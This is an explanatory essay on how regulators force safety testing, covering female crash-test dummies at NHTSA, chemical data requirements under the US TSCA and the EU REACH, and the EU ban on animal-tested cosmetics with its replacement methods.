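Data from real crashes suggest that this matters, though less for deaths than for injuries. NHTSA compared similar crashes and found that women's risk of death was 18 per cent higher than men's in older vehicles, 6.3 per cent higher in vehicles from 2010–2020 and 2.9 per cent higher in those from 2015–2020. In frontal crashes, women's risk was 46 per cent higher for moderate or worse injuries and 128 per cent higher for foot and ankle injuries. The agency ran 150 statistical models covering different injuries and types of crash, and women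 had a significantly higher risk in 26 per cent of them. That is far more than chance would produce, but most of the models showed no clear disadvantage for women. Height had no significant association with risk for 86 per cent of the injuries, so a scaled-down male dummy is unlikely to capture the difference.

The shape and response of a newer dummy, the THOR-05F, are based much more on female bodies, and it has about three times as many sensors. NHTSA and the manufacturer Humanetics built three prototypes between 2015 and 2018 (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update*, 2026). According to NHTSA's 2026 report to Congress, *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research*, rear-seat tests at 56 kilometres per hour then damaged the chest, broke sensors and lost data, so engineers had to redesign the dummy. NHTSA next tested three of the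 improved dummies in its own laboratory and sent another to three outside laboratories. It found no problems with consistency in more than 570 tests.

The report to Congress shows that it is taking longer to establish how the dummy's readings relate to injury than to establish that they are consistent. Researchers are still comparing the dummy with bodies that women donated to science, to work out how much risk of injury a given neck, chest or pelvis reading indicates. Without injury limits based on that work, a laboratory can record the forces on the dummy but cannot use them to decide whether a car should pass.

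Head injury raises a similar problem for dummies of both sexes. HIC uses only the head's straight-line acceleration, but twisting the head can also injure the brain. NHTSA's *Biomechanics* describes a newer measure, the brain injury criterion (BrIC), which uses the speed of rotation, but the regulation still uses HIC.

The federal rules include no dummy representing a woman of average size. Svensson (2026), in *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests*, tested average female and male dummies at 16 kilometres per hour in two car seats, from a Saab 9-3 and an Audi A4. Insurance and injury records had already shown that the seats differed in how well they protected each sex from whiplash. The two dummies moved noticeably differently, so a result for one could not replace a result for the other. Two seats are too few to show how common the problem is. NHTSA is still studying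 whether it needs an average female dummy for frontal crashes.

Even after a dummy is finished, the government cannot use it to enforce a standard without a new rule. NHTSA's *Anthropomorphic Test Devices; THOR 50th Percentile Adult Male Test Dummy* (2023) proposed a more lifelike dummy of an average man, and the 2026 report to Congress says officials are still considering the comments. The Department of Transportation released the design of the female THOR-05F in November 2025, but its use in official tests also depends on a final rule. NBC News' *Federal government to require car companies to use female crash test dummies* reported that new-car testing with it was not expected before 2027 or 2028.

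## Chemical testing under US and European law

The harm from an industrial chemical is much harder to see than a road death. A solvent or a flame retardant may take decades to cause a disease that has many other possible causes. By the 1970s tens of thousands of these chemicals were on sale, and companies had introduced many of them knowing little about their effects on people or wildlife. Toxicologists could test for many kinds of harm, and had long done so by feeding chemicals to rats and examining the damage. In 1981 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, began publishing guidelines so that laboratories would run these tests in the same way. But nobody had run them on most chemicals. A 1976 US law left it to the regulator to show that a test was needed. In 2006 the European Union adopted a law that made companies supply the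 data or stop selling the chemical.

### The circle in the 1976 American law

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) control chemicals that posed an "unreasonable risk", a term the Act did not define. About 62,000 chemicals were already on the market when the EPA began its reviews in 1979, and all of them could stay there untested unless the EPA acted.

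*Chemical Regulation*, John Stephenson's 2006 testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, explained that the EPA could order a test only if it found that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. The EPA also had to find either that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and that people or the environment might have substantial exposure. To use the first option, the EPA needed evidence of risk before it could order the tests that would provide such evidence. The second option required evidence of exposure instead, but the companies held much of the information about who used a chemical and how.

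Industry representatives told GAO that the EPA already had enough power, because it could first require companies to hand over any data they had and then decide whether to order tests. EPA officials answered that this meant writing two sets of rules. A single testing rule took two to ten years, and in 1994 officials had estimated that issuing one cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The official counts support the EPA's account. GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990) found that the agency had obtained complete test data for only six chemicals since 1976 and had not finished assessing those. By 2006 the EPA had required tests of fewer than 200 of the original 62,000 chemicals, or about 0.3 per cent. Many did not need a test, but GAO found in 1990 that nobody had listed the ones that could safely go untested.

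In 1998, the EPA asked companies to volunteer basic data on about 2,800 chemicals that they made or imported in quantities above roughly a million pounds a year. Companies could run tests, collect existing studies or use computer predictions. They agreed to cover most of the chemicals, but more than 200 had no sponsor.

Under TSCA, the EPA found it hard to restrict a chemical even when it had good data. In 1989, after ten years of work, it banned nearly all products containing asbestos, a mineral fibre that causes cancer. A federal appeals court struck down most of the ban in 1991. TSCA required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would give adequate protection, and the judges held that the agency had not properly compared a ban with milder measures. Doctors had known for decades that asbestos kills, so more toxicology would not have saved the rule. Stephenson counted five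 chemicals or groups of chemicals that the EPA had restricted in 30 years. EPA officials told GAO that the legal standard had generally discouraged them from trying to restrict chemicals.

### Why a company might prefer not to know

Companies ran so few tests of their own partly for reasons that the EPA's difficulties do not explain. Wendy Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, argued in *Commons Ignorance* (2004) that environmental law rewards companies for not knowing what harm they may cause. She pointed out that the law seldom requires them to study that harm, and that those that do can bring more regulation on themselves. Under TSCA, for example, a company had to report any substantial risk it learned of, so it could avoid having anything to report by not looking.

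This incentive can be strong. Suppose a chemical will earn its maker another €5 million, and a toxicity study costs €200,000. The study has a one in ten chance of revealing a harm that would end all sales, and a clean result would bring in €100,000 of extra business.

- Expected cost of the study: €200,000 + (0.1 × €5 million) = €700,000
- Expected gain: 0.9 × €100,000 = €90,000

On average, the company loses €610,000 by running the study. A government grant covering the study would not change its decision, because it would still expect to lose €410,000 from the risk of bad results. But if the law bars the sale of untested chemicals, not testing costs the company the whole €5 million, so the study is cheaper.

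Wagner's argument applies to ignorance that research could resolve. In the 1997 article *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, Wagner distinguished this "preventable" uncertainty from Alvin Weinberg's "trans-scientific" questions, such as the chance of a reactor disaster. A law can make preventable ignorance expensive, but it cannot make a company answer a question that nobody knows how to answer.

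The record under TSCA mostly fits her account. Stephenson testified that companies generally did not test new chemicals before notifying the EPA about them, because the law did not require it. The voluntary programme is some evidence against her account, because companies offered data on most of the high-volume chemicals when the EPA asked. But they were under public pressure and the data were basic, so the programme does not show that companies would volunteer expensive studies of cancer or birth defects.

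### "No data, no market"

The EU's chemicals law reverses the American arrangement. The law, called REACH (Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals), was adopted in 2006 and has been in force since 2007. Under a rule that officials call "no data, no market", a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) in Helsinki and may not sell it without a registration.

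How much a company must supply depends on its yearly tonnage, and each band adds to the requirements of those below it.

| Tonnes a year | Main additions to the file | Deadline for most existing substances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Physical properties, skin and eye effects, toxicity of a single dose, mutations in bacteria, short-term harm to water fleas and algae | May 2018 |
| 10 to 100 | A 28-day toxicity study, a screening test for effects on reproduction, short-term harm to fish, a safety assessment | May 2018 |
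| 100 to 1,000 | A 90-day toxicity study, effects on unborn young, long-term harm to aquatic life | May 2013 |
| Over 1,000 | Effects on unborn young in a second species, a fuller study of fertility and offspring, sometimes a cancer study | November 2010 |

Tonnage is easy for a regulator to check, but it is a rough substitute for exposure. Ten tonnes of a chemical sealed inside a factory may reach fewer people than one tonne in a household spray. In the lowest tonnage band, where the requirements are lightest, a company could submit an existing substance's physical properties without toxicity tests if there were no warning signs.

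REACH falls short of full approval regulation because ECHA does not have to judge the science in a company's file before sales begin. ECHA does check automatically that every required field has something in it. For the more demanding animal studies in the two highest tonnage bands, a company must submit a testing proposal and wait for a decision before running the study, but it may sell the substance while it waits.

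REACH produced far more files than TSCA had. By the last deadline, in May 2018, companies had submitted nearly 90,000 registrations covering 21,551 substances, according to CHEManager's *Last REACH Registration Period Completed*. There were more registrations than substances because several companies may register the same substance and share its data. ECHA's *REACH 2018 registration statistics* (2018) counts 10,708 substances registered at 1 to 100 tonnes for that deadline alone.

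### What the files contain

A registration shows that a company has submitted a file, which may hold little new evidence. By the end of 2013, ECHA had checked more than 1,000 of the files submitted for the first deadline and found at least one deficiency in 69 per cent of them. ECHA's director of evaluation, whose summary appears in BfR's *Data Availability in REACH Registrations*, noted that the agency had not chosen most of these files at random, so the figure does not give the failure rate for all files.

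The German Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) made a broader check for the country's environment agency. The agency's *REACH Compliance* (2017) covers 1,814 files on substances above 1,000 tonnes. Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020), in a report also titled *REACH Compliance*, then examined 2,053 files on substances between 100 and 1,000 tonnes. They checked eight topics in each file, including mutations, harm to unborn young and how quickly the substance breaks down. An entry passed this initial screening if it contained an accepted standard test of the substance itself, a proposal to run one, or a valid reason for not needing one. The auditors then examined the other justifications companies had given in 500 randomly chosen files.

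In this sample, 45 per cent of the entries met the requirements, 24 per cent did not, and the auditors could not decide about the remaining 31 per cent. At least 46 per cent of the files fell short on one or more topics. The auditors reached no conclusion on 76 per cent of the entries for reproductive toxicity.

Only 12 per cent of the entries in the full set of 2,053 files rested on a standard test of the registered substance. In 57 per cent, the company used a substitute for the test or gave a reason to leave it out. REACH allows this, partly to spare animals, so a low rate of standard tests does not by itself mean that companies broke the law. The audit was also generous, because Oertel and colleagues checked most substitutes for the right paperwork but did not assess whether the science behind them was sound.

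These results are the best reply to Wagner. A legal penalty for ignorance gives a company a reason to obtain an acceptable file as cheaply as it can. Suppose the company in the invented example can satisfy the law by arguing, in a €20,000 report, that its chemical resembles a harmless one. It saves €180,000 and avoids the risk of an unfavourable test result. The regulator then has to examine the report, so part of the burden returns to it.

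The other objection is cost. The toxicologists Thomas Hartung and Costanza Rovida estimated in *Nature* in 2009 that REACH would require 54 million animals and €9.5 billion over ten years. Their forecast was too high because it assumed at least 68,000 substances, more than three times the number companies later registered. The objection does not depend on this forecast. A full set of studies costs about the same for a chemical that sells in small amounts as for one that sells in bulk, so a company may withdraw a useful chemical because its profits cannot cover the tests. A regulator that chooses which substances to test can, in principle, spend the money on those most likely to be dangerous.

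Under TSCA, where each target needed its own rule, that selective approach achieved little. The 12 per cent of entries in the German audit that had standard tests amount to about 2,000, all from a single tonnage band. Some of those studies were older than REACH, but companies now had to gather them in one place. The European files are therefore a large improvement on the American record, provided that regulators have the resources to check them. REACH supports Wagner's claim that the law can make companies produce information, but also her critics' doubts about the quality of that information.

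### Similar molecules and computer models

The most common substitute in the German audit was *read-across*, in which a company infers the toxicity of one chemical from tests on a similar one. If a molecule proves harmless with a chain of eight carbon atoms and with a chain of 12, a chemist may argue that it will also be harmless with a chain of ten. This is reasonable when the body processes the molecules in the same way, but a small difference in structure can matter a great deal. Methanol has one carbon atom fewer than ethanol, the alcohol in wine, but the body turns methanol into formic acid, which can cause blindness or death.

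A company using read-across must explain why the two chemicals are alike and supply a sound study of the one whose data it is borrowing. Of the read-across cases that Oertel and colleagues examined, 61 per cent met the formal criteria, 17 per cent failed and 21 per cent remained undecided. Read-across is not fully a test method, because two experts with the same data can disagree about whether the molecules are similar enough.

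Computer models apply the same idea to many chemicals at once. A *quantitative structure–activity relationship* is an equation that links a measurable feature of a molecule to its toxicity. In 1981 the researcher H. Könemann published one for fish, based on tests of 50 industrial pollutants on guppies:

log(1 / LC<sub>50</sub>) = 0.871 × log P − 4.87

LC<sub>50</sub> is the concentration, in micromoles per litre of water, that kills half the fish. P measures how much more readily the chemical dissolves in octanol, an oily alcohol used to represent body fat, than in water. The equation gives an LC<sub>50</sub> of about 181 when log P is 3 and about 24 when log P is 4, so a tenfold increase in P makes a chemical about seven times as poisonous to a guppy. The equation works for substances that harm fish only by building up in their cell membranes. It underestimates the toxicity of those that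 also attack a particular nerve or enzyme.

The EPA was using both techniques long before 2006, so REACH can hardly be credited with inventing either. Under TSCA, a company had to notify the EPA 90 days before it began to manufacture a new chemical, but it did not have to test it. The EPA had about 700 new chemicals to review each year and hardly any data, so it developed methods for predicting toxicity from similar molecules. Stephenson said its reviews had led to some action to reduce the risks of more than 3,600 new chemicals, but he warned that the models were not always accurate and depended on having data for similar molecules. The EPA thus improved its methods because TSCA had failed to make companies supply test results. Academic chemists had been building such equations since the 1960s, so the EPA borrowed the principle and did much of the work of applying it.

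REACH itself contributed less to testing methods. ECHA worked with the OECD on free software for finding similar chemicals, and in 2015 it published a framework that its examiners use to judge read-across. That year the EU also changed REACH to require a newer study of fertility and offspring, but the OECD had adopted that test in 2011, and much of its design came from work on pesticides. For most of the required information, companies used laboratory tests the OECD had standardized years before. Unlike European cosmetics law, REACH set no date by which a replacement for animal tests had to exist.

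The data that companies filed did help researchers build new models. In 2018 Thomas Luechtefeld, Hartung and colleagues reported in *Toxicological Sciences* on software that drew heavily on the REACH files. Across nine hazards, they reported a balanced accuracy of 80 to 95 per cent, which is the average of the share of hazardous chemicals and the share of harmless ones that the software classified correctly. Most of the hazards were short-term effects such as skin irritation, for which many chemicals had test results. The few chemicals tested under TSCA would not have been enough to train such a model. REACH therefore led to some new methods indirectly, mostly for the kinds of harm that were already the easiest to test.

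### The American reform of 2016

Congress rewrote much of TSCA in 2016, in a law named after Senator Frank Lautenberg. The law let the EPA require a test by order, without writing a full rule. It also removed the "least burdensome" requirement that had defeated the asbestos ban, set deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals, and required the EPA to reach a decision on every new chemical before it went on sale. In 2024 the EPA banned chrysotile asbestos, the only form that companies still imported.

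The reform eased this circular requirement but did not remove it. According to EPA guidance, the agency may order a test if a chemical may present an unreasonable risk and the agency needs the information to find out. It may also order a test to get data it needs for a review already under way, which lets it begin without evidence of harm. But it must still justify each order, and it calls the work "complex and resource-intensive". Companies still do not have to test a new chemical before they notify the EPA.

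The EPA first used its power to order testing for Pigment Violet 29, a colouring for paints and plastics, according to JD Supra's *EPA Issues TSCA Section 4 Test Orders*. The results, together with data that the only American manufacturer volunteered, led the EPA to change how it assessed exposure and health effects and to publish a revised draft evaluation. The orders it announced in March 2022, covering eight chemicals, were only its third use of the power in nearly six years (EPA, 2022).

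The EPA has also tried to learn more from each test. It divided PFAS, a very large family of long-lasting "forever chemicals", into groups with similar features and chose members from more than 20 groups to test first. Here the regulator plans the read-across, so it can pick the chemicals whose results would be most informative about the others.

European data was another way out of the circle. GAO's *Toxic Substances*, a later report with the same title as the 1990 one, recommended that the EPA consider requiring companies to hand over the toxicity data they had already given ECHA. GAO treated the recommendation as met after Congress passed the 2016 reform. The EPA could then benefit from European law, which had placed the burden of proof on companies.

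Shortages of money and staff became the next obstacle. In *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), GAO found that the EPA had missed most of its deadlines for both new and existing chemicals since 2016, and attributed part of the delay to gaps in workforce planning.

### Both laws in 2026

In January 2026 the House Energy and Commerce Committee held a hearing on a draft bill that would change TSCA again, including its rules on testing. The *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (House Energy and Commerce Committee, 2026) would also limit the uses of a chemical that the EPA considers to its intended and known uses and those the agency could foresee as "more likely than not". Congress put the amendments off before the November elections. *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026) reported that Congress had extended the EPA's power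 to charge companies fees for its work under TSCA only until 11 December 2026. The Democrats then won both houses for the Congress that begins in 2027. *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (Aidala, 2026), a law firm's forecast from 12 November, described a renewal of the fees before the end of the year as possible and wider changes to the Act as unlikely.

The European Commission has given up a larger revision of REACH. It drafted a proposal in September 2025, which its own Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected that month. On 27 April 2026 Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not reopen the law at a time when companies needed legal certainty. This apparently ends the plan to make companies register polymers, the long molecules in plastics, according to National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets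 Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). The Commission could still demand more data on low-tonnage substances by changing the law's technical annexes.

Checking the existing files is slow. ECHA made 214 compliance checks in 2025, covering some 1,200 registrations and leading to 208 requests for more data, according to Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026). The agency judged 70 per cent of the replies it received that year to be sufficient. ECHA's latest five-yearly report found that the files had improved, but SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) lists missing data, poor data and late updates among the remaining problems.

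Britain copied REACH into its own law when it left the EU, but its regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), did not automatically receive the European files. HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025 (Article 54 reporting)* states that most registrations still contained little data at the end of 2025, because companies with older registrations had been given more time. British law has the same burden of proof as REACH, but most companies have not yet had to meet it.

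Even complete REACH files would leave a gap, because companies assess substances mainly one at a time, while people are exposed to many at once. Testing every combination is impossible, because 21,551 substances make more than 232 million pairs. *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?* (Lorusso, 2026) describes a proposed interim rule that would add a safety margin for unknown mixtures to each substance's assessment. With a factor of ten, for instance, regulators would accept only a tenth of the exposure they consider safe for the substance alone. In August 2026, the Commission's environment department drew attention to research in favour of such a factor, but EU law does not yet require one.

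## The European ban on animal-tested cosmetics

In European law, cosmetics include soap, toothpaste, shampoo and sunscreen as well as make-up. Companies had long tested their ingredients on rabbits, guinea pigs, mice and rats. In 2003 the European Union set dates after which this testing would be banned, although no alternative tests existed for several kinds of harm. Companies still had to show that their products were safe. The law was an unusual method-forcing rule because legislators created the need for new methods by banning tests that regulators already accepted.

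### Deadlines from 1993 to 2013

In 1993 the EU adopted a ban, starting in 1998, on the sale of cosmetics with newly animal-tested ingredients, but it allowed a postponement if the alternatives were not ready. Because they were not ready, the EU moved the date to 2000 and then to 2002. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2003/15/EC* (2003) replaced that ban with a firmer timetable.

Tests of finished products had to stop in September 2004. From 11 March 2009, companies could not test cosmetic ingredients on animals anywhere in the EU. For most kinds of harm, they also could not sell a cosmetic in the EU on the strength of new animal tests done elsewhere. For the most complex kinds, they could keep using new foreign tests until 11 March 2013. The directive named three of these:

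- *repeated-dose toxicity*, the harm from taking in a chemical every day for weeks or longer
- *reproductive toxicity*, the harm to fertility or to unborn young
- *toxicokinetics*, which is how the body absorbs, spreads, breaks down and gets rid of a chemical

The directive acknowledged that there were "no alternatives yet under consideration" for any of the three. The Commission later counted skin allergy and cancer in the same group. In the table, the information on the 2009 group comes from the European Commission (2011), and the information on the others comes from its communication *On the Animal Testing and Marketing Ban* (2013).

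| Kind of harm | Sales ban | Non-animal tests in 2011–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Skin corrosion and irritation, absorption through skin, damage triggered by sunlight | 2009 | Full replacement |
| Eye irritation, poisoning by a single dose, genetic damage | 2009 | Partial replacement |
| Skin allergy | 2013 | Several tests under review, none sufficient alone |
| Toxicokinetics, repeated-dose toxicity, cancer, reproductive toxicity | 2013 | No full replacement |

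Companies could keep using results from animal tests done before the deadlines. Most ingredients already in use could therefore stay on sale, and the ban mainly affected new ones.

### The 2011 forecast

The directive required the Commission to find out, at least two years before the 2013 deadline, whether the missing tests would be ready. The Commission asked industry, campaign groups, national governments and its own scientific committee on consumer safety to nominate experts in the five remaining areas. It asked those experts to review the existing methods and estimate how long full replacement would take. Adler, Basketter and colleagues published the findings in 2011 as *Alternative (Non-Animal) Methods for Cosmetics Testing*.

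"Alternative (non-animal) methods for cosmetics testing" estimated that fully replacing animal tests for skin allergy would take at least seven to nine years from 2010. Tests that could tell an allergen from a harmless chemical might arrive before 2017, but they would not show how strong an allergen was, and so how much of it a product could safely contain. For toxicokinetics, the paper estimated that researchers would need five to seven years to build the missing models of absorption through the lungs and excretion through the kidneys and bile, and longer to combine them with other methods. It could give no date for replacing animal tests for repeated-dose toxicity, cancer or reproductive toxicity.

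Cosmetics companies stood to benefit from a pessimistic forecast and had helped choose the forecasters. But in *An expert consortium review of the EC-commissioned report*, a separate panel of 17 independent experts from the United States, Europe and Japan strongly endorsed the report's conclusions.

### Why the Commission kept the deadline

The Commission considered keeping the ban's 2013 date, postponing it, or granting exemptions for new ingredients of unusual value. In its 2013 communication, it chose to keep the date but admitted that a full safety assessment without animals "in some respects is not even close".

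The Commission gave several reasons against delaying the ban or allowing exemptions. Parliament and the member states had set the deadlines to protect animal welfare, knowing that the science might not be ready, so a delay would override a political choice. Exemptions would favour large companies that could afford to gather the evidence, and would require the Commission to decide which cosmetic ingredients significantly benefited humanity or the environment. The Commission also feared that any change would weaken the determination to develop new tests. The earlier ban supports that fear, since companies that have seen two postponements have little reason to pay for research in time for a third deadline.

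The Commission did not think consumers would be less safe, because a company that could not demonstrate a product's safety could not sell it. This would keep dangerous products off the market, but the argument does not account for the good products that would also be lost. If a chemist invents a better sunscreen ingredient and no lawful test can show that it is safe, people keep using the older ones.

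### How laboratory tests replaced the mouse for skin allergy

A skin allergy begins when a chemical binds to proteins in the skin. Skin cells react to the damage, and immune cells carry the altered protein to a lymph node. There, other immune cells become able to attack the protein, and they multiply. In the standard mouse test, a laboratory put the chemical on the animals' ears for three days, then killed them and measured how fast the cells in their lymph nodes were multiplying.

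Gądarowska, Kalka and colleagues (2022), in *Alternative Methods for Skin-Sensitization Assessment*, describe how the newer tests measure or predict individual steps in this process. Three of them cover the first three steps:

1. A technician mixes the chemical with two short protein fragments and measures how much of each is left after 24 hours. An average loss of more than about 6 per cent counts as positive.
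2. Human skin cells carry an added firefly gene that makes them glow when a chemical switches on one of their defences. The result is positive if the glow becomes at least 1.5 times as bright.
3. A line of human immune cells spends 24 hours with the chemical. The result is positive if the cells display clearly more of either of two proteins that mark an immune reaction.

Any two results that agree decide the classification, so a laboratory often needs only two of the three tests. If each test classified 80 per cent of chemicals correctly and the tests' mistakes were unrelated, the majority result would be right for about 90 per cent of chemicals (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). In practice the gain is smaller because the tests share some weaknesses. For example, all three can miss a chemical that becomes an allergen only after skin enzymes alter it.

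To check that the protein test was reproducible, the EU's validation centre, ECVAM, had three laboratories run it on 24 chemicals labelled only with code numbers. According to the OECD's guideline for this test, a laboratory that repeats it can expect the same classification about 85 per cent of the time, and two laboratories can expect to agree about 80 per cent of the time. The OECD accepted the first two tests in 2015, the third in 2016 and the two-out-of-three rule in 2021.

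The OECD compared the combined rule with results from mice and from people. Against the mouse results, the rule correctly identified 82 per cent of the allergens and 85 per cent of the harmless chemicals. Against the human results, the figures were 89 and 88 per cent. The mouse test correctly identified 94 per cent of the human allergens but only 22 per cent of the chemicals that were harmless to people. The 88 and 22 per cent figures are each based on fewer than a dozen substances, so the mouse test may be better than this comparison suggests. There is no sign that the combined rule protects people less well overall, and researchers could check this only because they had decades of skin tests on human volunteers.

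Adler and colleagues were about right. The yes-or-no tests arrived before 2017, and the accepted combination came two years after the end of their predicted range of seven to nine years. The two-out-of-three rule still does not measure an allergen's strength. Another scheme in the same OECD guideline sorts allergens into stronger and weaker ones, but a company needs more detail than that to calculate a safe amount.

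### Why long-term toxicity is harder

Toxicologists use 28-day or 90-day studies on rats to find the highest daily dose that does no harm. A cosmetics assessor compares that dose with the amount a customer absorbs.

Suppose a 60-kilogram person uses 18 grams of sunscreen a day, and 5 per cent of it, or 900 milligrams, is a new ingredient. If 2 per cent of the ingredient passes through the skin, the body absorbs 18 milligrams, or 0.3 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. If rats tolerated 60 milligrams per kilogram, the safety margin is 60 / 0.3 = 200. Assessors usually want a margin of at least 100, which allows a factor of ten for differences between rats and people and another ten for differences among people. Under the ban, a company with a new ingredient can measure or estimate every figure in this calculation except the dose that rats tolerate, which requires an animal test.

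Skin allergy starts with one known chemical reaction, which a technician can reproduce in a tube. Long-term poisoning can start in many ways. A chemical may damage the liver, disturb a hormone that acts on another organ, or become harmful only after the liver converts it into something else. The harm may appear only after weeks of small injuries, but cells in a dish often survive only for days. The assessor also needs to know what dose is safe, which a yes-or-no test result doesn't show.

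Adding more cell tests does not easily solve this. If a laboratory runs 20 independent tests and each wrongly flags 5 per cent of harmless chemicals, about 64 per cent of harmless chemicals will fail at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). Ignoring isolated failures would reduce false alarms but could let through a chemical that harms only the kidney.

Researchers have therefore stopped trying to predict what would happen to a rat. They now find the lowest concentration at which a chemical noticeably changes human cells, use a computer model to estimate the concentration in a customer's blood, and check that the second is far below the first. In 2020 scientists at Unilever used this approach to assess the fragrance ingredient coumarin in a face cream. The method suits chemicals that barely enter the body, but it is less useful when the two concentrations are close, because many changes in a cell are harmless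 and researchers have not agreed on how to recognize the dangerous ones.

In its *Roadmap towards phasing out animal testing for chemical safety assessments* (2026), the European Commission treats the replacement of animal tests for skin allergy as a success, but calls replacing those for repeated-dose and reproductive toxicity "highly challenging". It expects the latter to require a new framework for judging safety as well as new tests. Regulators will have to decide how much protection the old animal studies gave before they can judge whether the new methods give as much.

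### How much the ban contributed

The Commission credits the cosmetics law with a "great increase" in validated methods. Its 2013 communication reports 13 new methods between 2003 and 2009, against six between 1998 and 2002. But the later period covers seven years and the earlier one five, so the rate rose from 1.2 to about 1.9 a year. If the underlying rate had not changed, at least 13 of the 19 methods would still fall in the later period by chance about one time in four. The earlier years are also a poor baseline, because the first cosmetics ban was already pending.

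The money and people committed to research on alternatives are better evidence. The Commission provided about €238 million for this research between 2007 and 2011. The Commission and the cosmetics industry then each put €25 million into SEURAT-1, a five-year programme in which more than 70 research teams worked on repeated-dose toxicity. Without a deadline, the industry would have had less reason to pay half. The Commission also credits the law with the creation of its partnership with companies from several industries to promote alternatives. According to the 2026 roadmap, the Commission's total support for such research over two decades is close to €1.5 billion, though that also covers drugs, pesticides and industrial chemicals.

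The skin allergy tests came from companies with a direct interest in the European market. Procter & Gamble developed the protein test, the fragrance maker Givaudan developed the test that uses glowing skin cells, and the Japanese cosmetics companies Kao and Shiseido developed the immune-cell test. *Alternative in vitro and in silico models to reduce animal use*, a review of methods in skin research, finds that most alternative models were developed to meet the need for cosmetics testing.

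Some of the work began before the ban. The EU set up ECVAM in 1991, after a 1986 law on laboratory animals and two years before its first cosmetics ban. Scientists were growing human skin in laboratories in the 1980s, and American campaigners had been pressing cosmetics companies to fund alternatives since about 1980. Procter & Gamble published its protein test in 2004, too soon after the directive to have been prompted by it. The United States began a large programme of cell-based chemical testing in 2008 without any federal ban on animal-tested cosmetics.

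The ban seems to have done more to bring skin tests into official use than to prompt their development. ECVAM endorsed a laboratory-grown skin model as a replacement for the rabbit irritation test in 2007, two years before the ban stopped companies from using the rabbit test, and the OECD accepted the method in 2010. By 2021, *Current EU regulatory requirements for the assessment of chemicals and cosmetic products* (Pistollato, Madia and colleagues) listed skin corrosion, skin irritation, serious eye damage and skin allergy among the effects that non-animal methods could address. For long-term toxicity, the same deadline and a dedicated research programme produced useful tools but no accepted replacement.

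### Ingredients that nobody tests

Companies can comply with the ban without any new test method by using only ingredients that already have animal data. In its impact assessment, the Commission found that the 2013 deadline could reduce access to new ingredients, but it could not say by how much, and companies and campaigners disagreed. A 2013 explanation of the ban, published on EUbusiness, acknowledged that companies could not use some ingredients because nobody could assess their safety. It also estimated that the complex tests still used 15,000 to 27,000 animals a year outside the EU. Abandoned ingredients are hard to count because companies have no reason to announce products they never developed.

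The directive allowed a member state to request an exemption, but only for an existing ingredient that was in wide use, had no substitute, and raised a specific, documented health problem. The Commission had received one request by March 2013, and it granted none in the years that followed.

Some other countries required animal tests for cosmetics, which conflicted with Europe's rules. The EU's highest court ruled in 2016 that a company may not use results from those tests to prove a product's safety in Europe. The conflict has since eased. *In Vitro Skin Models as Non-Animal Methods for Dermal Drug Development* reports that Canada banned animal testing for cosmetics in 2023 and that China has exempted some general-use cosmetics since 2021.

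### The Symrise rulings

The conflict with the EU's chemicals law, REACH, has been harder to resolve. Homosalate is a sunscreen ingredient used only in cosmetics, but anyone who imports enough of it must register it under REACH. In March 2018 the chemicals agency, ECHA, told the German company Symrise to supply three more animal studies: one lasting 90 days, one on unborn young, and one on fertility and offspring. It made similar demands for a second sunscreen ingredient. Symrise challenged both decisions, and ECHA's appeal board ruled against it in August 2020, as the agency announced in *Board of Appeal decisions concerning vertebrate animal testing on cosmetic ingredients* (2020).

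The EU General Court upheld the demand for animal studies of homosalate in *Case T‑656/20* (2023) on 22 November 2023. The cosmetics law forbids animal tests done "in order to meet the requirements" of that law. The judges read this to cover only tests that a company uses in a cosmetic's safety report. They also held that the cosmetics law protects people who use the finished product, while REACH also protects the workers who make it. Symrise could have avoided the studies by proving that workers had no or negligible exposure, but it had not made that case. The court decided *Case T‑655/20* (2023), on the other ingredient, the same day.

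Symrise and the campaign group Cruelty Free Europe had argued that an ingredient that is safe for customers must be safe for factory workers, because customers rub sunscreen into their skin repeatedly while workers wear protective equipment. This is reasonable if the ingredient has been shown to be safe for customers. But in 2021 the Commission's scientific committee concluded that homosalate was not safe at the 10 per cent then permitted, and the EU has since restricted it to face products, at no more than 7.34 per cent.

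The appeal board explained that a company cannot use the new rat studies to show that its sunscreen is safe, but the sunscreen may have to come off the market if the rats fall ill. The animal protection group PETA objected that a company could also advertise a cosmetic as free of animal testing after an ingredient had gone through a full set of REACH studies. CosmeticsDesign-Europe's *“Toothless” ban on animal testing for cosmetics “virtually meaningless”* (2023) reported that Cruelty Free Europe was angry and that campaigners put the number of animals involved at more than 5,500. The rulings also weaken the incentive to develop replacements, because a company that invests in animal-free methods for a new ingredient may still have to pay for rat studies.

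### The Commission's plan in 2026

More than 1.2 million Europeans signed a petition to strengthen the cosmetics ban and end animal testing more widely. The Commission promised them a plan in 2023 and adopted it on 1 June 2026. The plan covers 15 areas of law, including REACH, and in it the Commission calls progress so far "too slow". Laboratories in the EU used more than 15 million animals for tests required by regulators between 2015 and 2023, almost 40 per cent of them to assess the safety of chemicals.

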